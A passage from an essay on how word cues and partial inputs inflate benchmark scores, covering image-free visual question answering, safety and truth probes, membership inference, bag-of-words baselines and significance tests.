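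Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether the cues mislead probes meant to detect truth. They trained probes on embeddings of TruthfulQA answers from nine models, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and length typical of a true one. With Llama-3.2-3B, a probe trained on the full set picked the true answer in 26.7% of pairs, far below chance, and one trained on the cleaned set did so in 45.0%. Cleaning the training data clearly helped with five of the nine models. On 131 naturally worded pairs, it made no clear difference for any model. So the probes had partly learned the style of TruthfulQA's answers, and the Llama result suggests that cleaning only partly corrected this.

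### Visual questions without the picture

An obvious partial-input baseline for tests with images is to remove the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and often described the missing picture in detail. When asked about non-existent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a disease more often than it reported that the patient was healthy.

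These percentages overstate how well models do without the missing input, because some of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scores 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it keeps 71% of its accuracy. But guessing alone would score 20%. Measured from chance, the model still keeps (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20), or 57%, on questions that should require the images.

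The clearest result comes from ReXVQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on about 573,000 questions and their answers from the training set. On held-out questions, without seeing an X-ray, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that many of ReXVQA's answers can be predicted from the questions alone. It doesn't show medical skill, because the model, unlike the radiologists, had learned which answers are common in this dataset.

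Asadi and colleagues clean a benchmark by removing every question that at least one tested model answers correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. The method also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions, and the filter would delete them. Every model got the remaining questions wrong when answering from the text alone. That helps explain why GPT-5.1 scores a worse-than-chance 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA even with images.

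The cleaning reversed the order of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on two benchmarks. These reversals could be noise, because the two models are only one or two points apart on the cleaned versions, which have about 400 to 500 questions left.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate two reasons a model can answer without the image. They first test a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, without training it on the benchmark. Then they divide the questions into five parts, train the model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this so that each part is tested once. The first score reflects what the model already knows, and the increase after training reflects patterns in the benchmark.

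| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (objects and depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use templates to generate their questions, and the patterns are easy to find. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases.

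MMMU has few such patterns, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from GPT-4o's training. In that case, removing patterned questions wouldn't help much, and the questions would have to depend more on the image.

Removing patterned questions from VSI-Bench made scores depend more on the video. Brown and colleagues deleted 54% of the questions and tested a video model trained on similar ones. Its score fell from 57.1 to 48.7 with the video and from 44.7 to 32.0 without it, so the gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4.

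Wrong options can help a model answer medical questions without the image they require. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, picked 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed need the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.9% with the image but fell to 20% without it.

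So the original options must have helped GPT-5 guess. It may have memorised the question, or picked the diagnosis that most of the options resembled. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which is the better response even though an accuracy score penalises it.

High scores without images are also common in other recent tests. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answers 57.1% of the questions in the video benchmark MMVU without the video. *VMMU* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 51.5% on Vietnamese exam questions without the images, compared with 25.9% by chance.

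Tests of whether a model knows when to abstain can also contain word cues. In these tests, some questions can't be answered from the picture, and the model should notice this. According to *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), a probe that reads only the question can identify the unanswerable items in one part of the benchmark MM-UPD with an AUROC of 100%, because the developers created those items by removing options or using standard phrases.

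### What safety probes detect

Developers want to recognise harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. One method trains a probe on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. If the probe works, that does not by itself show that it reads a representation of harmfulness in the model.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, report that probes on Qwen2.5-7B reached AUROCs of 0.976 for toxicity and 0.974 for jailbreaks. But word counts alone can also do very well at similar tasks. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compares probes for malicious prompts with naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers, using counts of words and short word sequences. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% on most combinations of datasets.

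A model computes its activations from the words of the prompt, so a probe can recover many of those words from the activations. A probe that used only the recovered words would probably score about as well on such data as the probes people have trained. High scores alone are therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary, though they don't show that it detects only vocabulary. Lee and Kondor also transferred their toxicity probe from Qwen to Mistral-7B without new labels, and it still scored 0.926. That result doesn't show whether the probe detects more than vocabulary either, because both models process the same words.

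A probe that relies on word cues may be useful for filtering ordinary traffic, but it can fail when the usual words are missing or occur in a harmless context. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) gives the example of a classifier for model outputs that uses TF-IDF (word counts weighted by rarity). Its weights showed that it had mainly learned to recognise the style of instructions, so it could mistake a harmless text in that style for a successful jailbreak.

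Matched pairs, in which similar texts have opposite labels, are a better test. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers score 0.976 to 0.987 on broad safety data but only 0.535 to 0.567 on a set of matched pairs called Twin-70. A probe that did well on Twin-70 would have to use something other than the broad data's vocabulary.

But matched pairs can contain cues of their own. When trained on some pairs and tested on others, text-only classifiers scored 0.865 to 0.955 across four sets of pairs. On Twin-70, probes on the activations of three models were no better than these classifiers. So even a good score on matched pairs should be compared with text-only baselines trained the same way, including some that use more than single words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the best of four text-only classifiers for unsafe prompts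 used sequences of three to five characters.

In some safety tests, the task is to judge whether a conversation complies with a given rule, which should require reading both. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examines seven public benchmarks of this kind and finds four unsuitable for testing a probe. In SafePyramid, a TF-IDF classifier scores at least 0.90 at every level of difficulty when given only the rule, and exactly 0.5 when given only the conversation. Some rules evidently have one label much more often than the other. On pairs with the same rule and opposite labels, the score from word features drops to 0.5.

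The same study tested a guard model, a language model trained to judge compliance, on 543 items from another benchmark. The guard scored 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with an unrelated one and 0.913 with no policy. A guard that applied the policy should have done best with the correct one.

Word cues can predict labels even when experts assigned them. On AIReg-Bench, which experts labeled, TF-IDF given only the document reaches 0.957. Where a program assigned the labels by checking a mechanical rule, the word baseline scored only 0.574.

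Some probes do not depend mainly on word cues. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained probes to recognise the relation between two entities, such as parent and child, while a model writes a sentence about them. Just before the model writes the second name, the probes take as input the separate contributions of its attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier words to the current position. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, the probes were right about 90% to 91% of the time in four models, compared with 20% for guessing.

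Because the probe is linear and each head's contribution is a sum over earlier words, Popovič and Färber could calculate how much each word contributed to a decision. Only a small fraction of the probe's errors fitted the pattern expected if a misleading word had caused them.

This is better evidence than a high score alone because it examines what the probe used. It still doesn't show that word counts would fail on the same task, since the analysis is about errors and correct decisions may also depend on individual words. In a sentence that calls someone the "mother of" another person, those words express the relation, and a probe should use them. Individual words are a less reliable guide to whether a request is harmful, because "kill" can apply to a person or a computer process.

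### Membership inference

Word cues can also make a method appear to detect what a model has memorised. A membership-inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, typically by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Such attacks matter for privacy and copyright disputes.

In 2024, Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr compared published attacks with "blind" baselines, which don't use the model at all. The baselines used dates in the text or simple classifiers on its words. They beat the best attacks on eight published test datasets.

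They could do so because the texts known to be in the training data (members) and those known not to be (non-members) came from different sources or periods, much like ISOT's true and false articles. If the members are Wikipedia pages from before a model's training and the non-members are newer pages, a mention of a recent year identifies a page as a non-member. An attack on the model could pick up the same difference, since the model predicts texts about recent events less accurately. A high score on such data therefore doesn't show that the attack detects membership.

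The usual remedy is to draw members and non-members at random from the same collection before training. The text can then predict membership only by luck, so a blind classifier has an expected AUROC of 0.5. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tested several attacks on random splits, using models trained on a public collection called the Pile, and found that most attacks barely beat guessing.

Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried a much stronger attack in 2025. They trained many reference models on different random samples of web text, then compared a model's behaviour on a text with that of reference models that had and hadn't been trained on it. This worked better than guessing on models with up to a billion parameters, but the AUROC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. There is therefore some real membership signal, but it is much weaker than the scores on the earlier datasets suggested.

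## How to run and read a bag-of-words check

A bag-of-words check on an ordinary benchmark task is easy to build, as were the blind baselines that cast doubt on membership-inference attacks. It requires the dataset, a tokenizer and a logistic regression, and usually takes a few minutes on a laptop. It is harder to make the comparison fair and to decide whether a difference of one or two points means anything.

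### The procedure

1. Set both floors. Count the labels in the test set and compute the majority floor and the chance floor. If the benchmark doesn't use accuracy, run the constant answer and the random guesses through its own metric, because every metric has a different floor.
2. Fit the bag of tokens under the model's conditions: the same training and test items, the same number of training texts and the same amount of tuning. Build the vocabulary from the training texts only. If the model answers without training, compare it with the cosine between word counts, but fit a probe on the counts as well. Only the probe can reveal that certain words go with certain labels.
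3. Add other simple baselines. Counts of two-word sequences pick up cues such as "not all". Averages of static word vectors such as GloVe let the classifier treat "sure" like "yes". Partial inputs reveal whether the task needs the question or the picture at all.
4. Repeat the comparison with a grouped split, which keeps all items from the same template, minimal pair or source text on one side.
5. Compare the systems item by item. Save every answer and count the items that only one of the two systems gets right.
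6. Inspect the words that contribute most to the baseline's decisions.
7. Remove or balance those words, then retest both the baseline and the model.

Embedding entries are much smaller than word counts. To tune the probes equally in step 2, it is therefore fairer to choose the penalty on large weights separately for each probe, using held-out training items, than to use the same penalty for all of them.

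For step 6, a word's importance depends on both its weight and how much its count varies across texts. Suppose "chisel" has a weight of 3 but occurs in one text out of 1,000, while "not" has a weight of 1 and occurs in a third of the texts. If a word occurs at most once per text, its count has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of texts that contain it. Multiplying the weight by the standard deviation gives about 0.09 for "chisel" and 0.47 for "not", so "not" does far more to separate the texts.

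Deleting "not" in step 7 changes what a text means, so a model may lose points even if it understands the text. Balancing avoids this by adding or dropping items until the word is equally common under each label, much as Audit-Prune does for TruthfulQA. But a repair can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro adds wrong options to MMLU to make it harder, and when Balepur and colleagues ran BenchMarker on it, they found that some of the added options were implausible and others were also correct.

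The other pitfall is that deleting any words, not just the cues, may lower scores. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) faced a similar problem in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, which tested whether search improves when each passage's section headings are added in front of it before the model computes the embedding. Any added text changes an embedding, so they also tried a placebo of real headings from other documents. On a variant of nDCG@10, the right headings beat the placebo by 0.010 on Wikipedia articles and 0.016 on scientific papers, so the headings' content made a small difference. The equivalent placebo for a word cue is to delete other words that are just as common but have weights near zero.

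### The majority floor on Task 12

PUB's Task 12, on whether a conversation takes an assumption for granted, shows what happens without step 1. Sun and colleagues give a random baseline of 71.7% and a bag-of-tokens score of 83.6%. Nine of the fourteen models score exactly 85.2%. The scores fit a test set of 513 items, which gives these counts:

| System | Accuracy | Correct items out of 513 |
|---|---|---|
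| S-BERT | 85.6 | 439 |
| Nine models, including GTE-Qwen and both OpenAI models | 85.2 | 437 |
| Linq-Mistral | 84.0 | 431 |
| Bag of tokens | 83.6 | 429 |
| Angle | 83.4 | 428 |
| MXBAI-Large | 82.8 | 425 |
| Stella | 79.3 | 407 |

Nine models that differ in size, training and developer are unlikely to get the same number of items right if they are using the text. They probably all give the most common label every time, which would make 85.2% the majority floor.

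This is an inference, since the paper doesn't give the label counts, but the random baseline offers a rough test of it. With two labels and a share p for the common one, random guessing scores r = p² + (1 − p)² on average, so:

p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

For r = 0.717 this gives p = 82.9%, close to 85.2%. Conversely, if the common label's share were 85.2%, random guessing would have an expected score of 74.8%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points on 513 items. The reported 71.7% is two standard deviations lower, which is a little unusual but possible. Counting the labels in the test set would almost settle the matter, and a table of each model's answers by true label would settle it completely, because a model that always gives the common label gets every item with the other label wrong.

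If the inference is right, no system has shown any ability on Task 12. S-BERT gets two more items right than a program that ignores the text, and Stella gets 30 fewer. This also changes how to interpret GTE-Qwen's record as the only model that beats word counts on all 26 tasks, because it apparently learned nothing on Task 12, where its lead is smallest, at 1.6 points.

The identical scores also imply that the probes were trained on unbalanced data. MTEB's usual procedure draws the same number of training texts for each label, which would not teach a probe to always give the common one. Unbalanced training fits the evidence from Task 6 that Sun and colleagues trained their probes on most of the available items.

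Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each label, would have exposed the problem, because a constant answer always scores 50% on a two-label task. Cohen's κ gives a constant answer zero. Balepur and colleagues report several metrics when they test how well language models detect writing errors in exam questions. On questions written for students, only a small share of the checks find an error:

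| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

GPT-5 has the lowest accuracy of the three, although it is the only one that finds a useful number of errors. F1 can also mislead. In the same study's test for questions that are already online, always answering "yes" has an F1 of 0.70, while GPT-5 with Google search, the most reliable method, has 0.68. GPT-5 with Google search has the higher accuracy, at 0.71 compared with 0.54.

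### Sampling error on Task 10

Nine models score 1.0 to 8.4 points below the bag-of-words baseline on Task 10. Whether these gaps are meaningful depends on the size of the test set. Task 10 has 2,100 items, but the test set probably had only 420, a fifth of them, since every reported score, including the two baselines', corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 420.

For two accuracies p₁ and p₂, each measured on n items, the standard error of the difference is:

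SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

This formula treats the two systems as if they had answered separate sets of items. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to the choice of test items. For word counts (86.0%) and E5-Mistral (85.0%), the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points with 420 items and would be 1.1 with 2,100. E5-Mistral's one-point deficit is smaller than either. OpenAI-Small's 7.9-point deficit is about three standard errors even with 420 items.

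But both systems answered the same items, and a paired test makes use of that. McNemar's test ignores the items on which both are right or both are wrong. Let b be the number of items that only the baseline gets right and c the number that only the model gets right. If the systems were equally good, each of these b + c items would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that so many tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c do. For larger counts, one can use the approximation:

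z = (|b − c| − 1) / √(b + c)

A z above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

The published accuracies are enough to calculate b − c but not b + c. OpenAI-Large gets 12 fewer items right than word counts. If the two systems disagree on 20 items, the split is 16 to 4 and the p-value is 0.012. If they disagree on 60, the split is 36 to 24 and the p-value is about 0.16. Whether the 2.9-point deficit is convincing therefore depends on the answers to individual items, which only the researchers have.

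However, the accuracies limit b + c. It is smallest if the model gets nothing right that the baseline gets wrong, and largest if the two never miss the same item. The table gives the p-value at both extremes, assuming 420 test items. The three models it omits fall between S-BERT and BGE-Base.

| Model | Deficit in points | Deficit in items | Unpaired standard errors | p, fewest disagreements | p, most disagreements |
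|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral | 1.0 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI-Large | 2.9 | 12 | 1.1 | below 0.001 | 0.33 |
| Jasper | 4.1 | 17 | 1.6 | below 0.001 | 0.17 |
| S-BERT | 7.0 | 29 | 2.6 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI-Small | 7.9 | 33 | 3.0 | below 0.001 | 0.009 |
| BGE-Base | 8.4 | 35 | 3.1 | below 0.001 | 0.006 |

Of the nine deficits, six are significant at the usual 5% level whatever the item-level answers are. Whether those of OpenAI-Large and Jasper are significant depends on the item-level answers, and E5-Mistral's can't be. The finding that some trained models do worse than word counts on Task 10 therefore holds, but six of fourteen is a safer count than nine.

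These p-values are calculated as if each comparison were the only one, but with fourteen models, some could be low by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 0.05/14, the second with 0.05/13 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. After this correction is applied to the unpaired differences of all fourteen models, five of the nine deficits remain significant, but S-BERT's does not.

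The paired bootstrap has the same purpose as McNemar's test but works with any metric averaged over items, including nDCG@10. A program draws n items at random from the test set, with replacement, so some items occur more than once and others not at all. It then scores both systems on the sample and records the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences form a confidence interval. For OpenAI-Large's deficit of 2.9 points, the interval would run from about 0.8 to 4.9 points with 20 disagreements and from −0.7 to 6.5 with 60. If the interval includes zero, you can't tell from the test items which system is better.

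Both methods assume that the items are independent, which Task 10's items aren't. Its templates generate up to twelve items about the same skateboards, and a system that misreads one of them may misread several. One can account for this by drawing whole groups of related items. Kuehlkamp and colleagues drew whole documents in their bootstrap, because systems tend to get questions about the same document right or wrong together. They also applied the Holm correction to four comparisons fixed in advance. On Task 10, drawing whole template groups would probably widen the intervals, so some of the six deficits might no longer be significant. The random choice of training sample is a separate source of error, which one can measure by refitting the probes on several random samples of the training data.

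It also helps to calculate beforehand how many items a comparison needs. Suppose two systems disagree on a share q of the items and their true accuracies differ by d. For an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% level, the test needs roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 · q / d²

If two systems disagree on 10% of the items, it takes about 310 items to detect a five-point difference between their scores, about 870 to detect three points and about 7,800 to detect one point. A 420-item test set is too small to confirm a one-point difference, even if the systems disagree on only four items.

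### Common results and what to do next

"At the floor" in the following table means within sampling error of the majority floor, or of random guessing if the labels are balanced.

| Result | Example from the pilot study | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Task 1: GTE-Qwen 100.0, word counts 81.2 | Single words predict most labels | Balance the cue words and retest |
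| Model high, baseline at the floor | Task 7: Linq-Mistral 88.6, word counts 50.4 | Matching single words isn't enough | Try a trained probe, word pairs and partial inputs |
| Model below baseline | Task 10: OpenAI-Small 78.1, word counts 86.0 | The data contain a word cue that the model's embedding lacks or its probe misses | Test the difference, then try to predict the cue words from the embedding |
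| Both at the floor | Task 12: most models 85.2, word counts 83.6 | Neither system has learned the task, or the labels are unreliable | Report balanced accuracy and have people check the labels |
| Baseline below chance | Task 6: word counts 12.5, random guessing 51.0 | The training set contains near-copies of test items with the opposite label, or wrong options repeat the question's words | Use a grouped split, or compare the options' word overlap |

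When both scores are high, the cue may exist only in this dataset or may be a general feature of the language. Training the baseline on different data helps distinguish the two. Jeretič and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model on a general dataset, and it did poorly on Task 10, which suggests that the cue in that task is largely specific to the templates.

### When the baseline is weak

A baseline that scores at the floor doesn't prove that a dataset has no cues. The bag may lack the cue, for example if the label depends on the order of two words or on the length of an answer option. Or the bag may contain the cue in a form that the classifier can't use. For example, no logistic regression on single words can label all four of the meteor sentences behind Task 6 correctly, but a decision tree on the same counts could by checking first for "coal" and then for "very", which requires no understanding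 of meteors or sarcasm.

A weak baseline also makes models look better than they are. In 2009, Timothy Armstrong and colleagues found that many search papers reported improvements over weak baselines, and that these improvements didn't add up to better search over time. In 2018, Jimmy Lin made the same criticism of neural ranking models, pointing to two papers whose models did no better than a well-tuned method that only counts words.

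Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, tested Lin's claim in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019). They collected 109 papers from 2005 onward that reported results on Robust04, a test collection with 249 usable queries from a 2004 competition. Their baseline was RM3 at its default settings. RM3 searches once with BM25, adds frequent words from the top results to the query, and searches again.

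| | All 109 papers | 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the 2004 competition's median | 36 | 8 |
| Best result below that median | 25 | 4 |
| Best result below untuned RM3 | 65 | 12 |

The highest score in the survey came from 2009, and no neural paper had reached it. Some of the papers aimed for something other than better search results, such as speed, so the table somewhat overstates the problem.

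Yang and colleagues then let five neural models rerank the results of a tuned RM3 search. Only one, DRMM, improved them significantly. In its original paper, DRMM had raised plain BM25's average precision from 0.255 to 0.279. Added to RM3, it raised the score from 0.299 to 0.313 in one set-up and from 0.303 to 0.315 in the other. The gain over the stronger baseline was about half as large, and RM3 alone beat DRMM's original result. DRMM also works mainly by matching words, so its gain is not evidence that neural models of the time made good use of meaning.

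The researchers conceded that they had tested only one toolkit's versions of five models, with little training data. They concluded that some of the reported gains were illusory, not that neural search was useless. Later models have made real progress. In Velev and Spitz's 2026 evaluation, 24 systems clearly beat BM25 on average. Still, readers can learn little about a model from its lead if a slightly better word-counting method erases it.

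For search, the equivalent of a bag-of-words check is to run BM25 on the test questions, as Kuehlkamp and colleagues did in their study of document structure. They had a language model write questions about 200 Wikipedia articles, then rejected any question that shared four consecutive words with the passage that answers it or had too much overall word overlap. The model reworded the remaining questions, which had to pass the same filter again. BM25 ranked the right passage first for only 36.3% of the final 951 questions, and for 22.7% of 4,303 questions that people had asked about scientific papers. The researchers conclude that keywords alone don't solve the test.

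That is a fair conclusion for most of the questions. But the collection contains thousands of passages, so guessing would almost never rank the right one first, and keyword matching does so for more than a third of the Wikipedia questions. The share ranked first also isn't comparable with the study's main metric, which gives credit for right passages anywhere in the top ten. Scoring BM25 on that metric would show how much of the embedding models' performance keyword matching can achieve.

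### Usable information

The result of a bag-of-words check depends on both the data and the method used to analyze them. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) makes this precise, building on a 2019 definition by Yilun Xu and colleagues. The paper gives the example of encrypted text. Encrypting a film review removes none of the information about whether its writer liked the film, but an ordinary classifier can no longer use it.

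Let V be a family of classifiers, such as every logistic regression on word counts. A classifier f in V assigns a probability f[x](y) to label y when it sees text x, and f[∅](y) when it sees an empty text. Then:

H(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that any f in V can reach

H(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is without the text, and H(Y | X) measures how uncertain it remains when this family of models can use the text. The difference, I, is the usable information in bits. On the four meteor sentences, the best logistic regression on word counts gives each label a probability of 50%, so I is 0. For decision trees on the same counts, I is 1 bit, the maximum for a balanced two-way label.

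Usable information already accounts for the majority floor. Suppose two systems are both 85.2% accurate. The first always gives the common label on a lopsided task like Task 12. Its H(Y) and H(Y | X) are both about 0.60 bits, so it has extracted no usable information. The second works on a task with balanced labels and gives each of its answers a probability of 85.2%. Its H(Y) is 1 bit and its H(Y | X) is about 0.60 bits, so it has extracted about 0.40 bits.

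To estimate the quantity, one trains two classifiers from the family, one on the texts and one on empty texts with the same labels, and averages over held-out items. Each item also gets its own score, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

where g is the classifier trained on empty texts, g′ the one trained on the real texts and y the correct label. If g gives the correct label 50% and g′ gives it 90%, the PVI is 0.85 bits. If g′ gives it only 20%, the PVI is −1.32 bits, so the text has misled the classifier. With word counts as the family, a list of items sorted by PVI shows which ones the cue words solve and which ones they get wrong. An item's PVI is specific to the dataset, because "That was great!" may be a more typical positive review of a restaurant than of a film.

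Ethayarajh and colleagues also measured how much usable information remains when part of the input is removed. For BERT, word order matters little on SNLI, even though the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a popular hate speech dataset, 50 potentially offensive words carry most of the information that BERT can use. A classifier could therefore do well on that dataset and still miss hate speech that avoids those words.

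The method has practical limits. It depends on the classifier's probabilities as well as its answers, so an overconfident classifier scores badly. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten rounds, usable information fell to its lowest value, but accuracy dropped only slightly from its peak. Small datasets give unreliable estimates, which would be a concern with Task 10's 420 test items. PVI scores also vary between models, with correlations above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, a smaller test of grammatical judgement.

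The definition also explains how a large model can score below word counts. If one family contains another and both can match the label shares, the larger family can extract at least as much information. But the family of linear probes on fixed embeddings need not contain the family of linear probes on word counts, because there may be no embedding weights that reproduce the rule "some" plus "not". Retraining the whole model on the task would remove this restriction, since a transformer can learn to detect two words. If BGE-Large still scored below word counts on Task 10, the cause would have to be the training procedure or too little data.

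## What such results show about understanding

People can draw two opposite conclusions from comparing models with word counts. One is that a model's high score shows nothing about understanding if word counts also solve the task. The other is that a model that scores below word counts doesn't understand what it reads. Sun and colleagues come close to the first conclusion when they discuss Task 1 and to the second when they discuss Task 10. Each conclusion depends on an assumption that holds for only some tasks.

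### When word counts solve the task

The first argument runs as follows:

1. A classifier on word counts scores well on the task.
2. Such a classifier doesn't have the ability the task is named after.
3. So a system can score well without the ability.
4. So a model's high score is no evidence that the model has the ability.

Pacchiardi and colleagues rely on the second premise when they argue that their classifiers cannot develop the abilities being tested. The premise is clearly true when an ability depends on word order, such as working out who bit whom, but less clearly true for interpreting indirect answers, since "I would like that" means "yes" after almost any question.

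The step from 3 to 4 depends on how likely a model without the ability would be to get the same score. Suppose you give a model a 50% chance of being able to draw implicatures. If it can, it has a 90% chance of scoring above 85 on some test, and if it can't, a 5% chance. A score above 85 then raises your estimate from 50% to 95%. But if a word cue gives models without the ability a 90% chance of scoring above 85 too, the same score leaves your estimate at 50%, because it is no longer evidence for the ability, and it isn't evidence against it either.

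A score well above the baseline, like GTE-Qwen's on Task 1, can still be some evidence of understanding, because the model must use more information than the word-count probe did. But that extra information could be just that "sure" is similar in meaning to "yes".

The argument is also weaker for models that answer without training on the task. A generative model that sees no examples can learn the benchmark's word cues only if its training data included similar items. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that language models' scores were distributed similarly on benchmarks with strong and weak word cues. If the models relied heavily on those cues, they would probably score higher where the cues are strong, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

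### When a model scores below word counts

The second argument is shorter:

1. The model scores below word counts on the task.
2. A system with the ability would score at least as high as word counts.
3. So the model lacks the ability.

The argument's second premise holds only if the ability being tested includes the cue found in word counts. On Task 10, that cue is probably that "some" and "not" occur together only in entailments, which is an accident of the templates. "Some skateboards did not tip over" contradicts "All skateboards tipped over", but the rule would label the pair an entailment because it contains both words. Readers of English do not need this rule, so a model that never learned it is not missing part of the ability.

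People might also score below the 86.0% that word counts reach on this task. In the PUB study, their agreement with the official labels had a phi coefficient of only 0.40. That corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 0.629 + 0.40 × (1 − 0.629), or 78%, if people used each label about as often as it appears in the official labels and chance is the 62.9% from random guessing. A score that depends on learning one dataset's conventions from labelled examples is a poor minimum standard for understanding English. If people do score below it, the second argument would imply that fluent English speakers lack the ability to understand "some".

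However, detecting some word cues is part of the ability being tested. If no classifier can tell from an embedding whether the text contained "not", the embedding can't support judgements that depend on negation. Scoring below a bag-of-words baseline is a good reason to test a model's embeddings this way. If the classifiers fail, that is evidence about the embedding, but the network that produced it might still have represented the word internally.

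### Which cues are spurious

Both arguments therefore depend on whether a word cue is a legitimate part of the task. Researchers disagree about this, and "not" is a difficult case because it often predicts the label but also contributes to a sentence's meaning.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues take the strictest position in *Competency Problems* (2021), which is that no single word should predict the label in a language understanding task. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but it can also occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence. A classifier that relies on the word has learned how people tend to write reviews. That is useful for sorting reviews, but it doesn't show that the classifier can work out what a sentence means. By this standard, "not" is a spurious cue wherever it predicts a label.

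They also model how such cues arise. Suppose a word would occur equally often with two labels, but writers discard a share r of the items in which it has the unexpected one. Among the remaining items that contain the word, the share with the expected label is:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 · (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the word predicts the label 67% of the time. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce this share and only makes the cue easier to detect. Their test for cues is:

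z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

where n is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without a cue. SNLI has three equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3. A word with a share of 50% over 100 occurrences gets a z of 3.5, and a word with 36% over 10,000 occurrences gets 5.7. Because the test covers about 28,000 words at once, the threshold is close to 5 and only the second word counts as a cue. Ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "there" had some of the highest values.

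Models do pick up these weak cues. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI a single word in an otherwise empty item. On average, the model gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for words with a high z than for words with a low z.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words leaves some shortcuts in place, and that balancing too much removes what a model is supposed to learn. In their example, a training set has four texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but a set of two-word texts would then contain nothing to learn.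 In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the label.

They also argue that some of these correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about a situation should assume that the recipient is happy. They consider the word "not" a debatable case, since it could be called a genuine sign of contradiction.

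This second objection is mainly about training data. It is weaker against balanced test sets, because a model can learn from other data that gifts usually please people and still be tested on a case where a gift doesn't.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) distinguishes whether a word helps predict the label from whether changing the word would change the label. In his example, the reviewers happen to love pizza, so "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" in "The pizza was great" doesn't change the sentiment. A classifier that relies on "pizza" will fail with reviewers who have other tastes.

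Negation is different. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, made up as follows:

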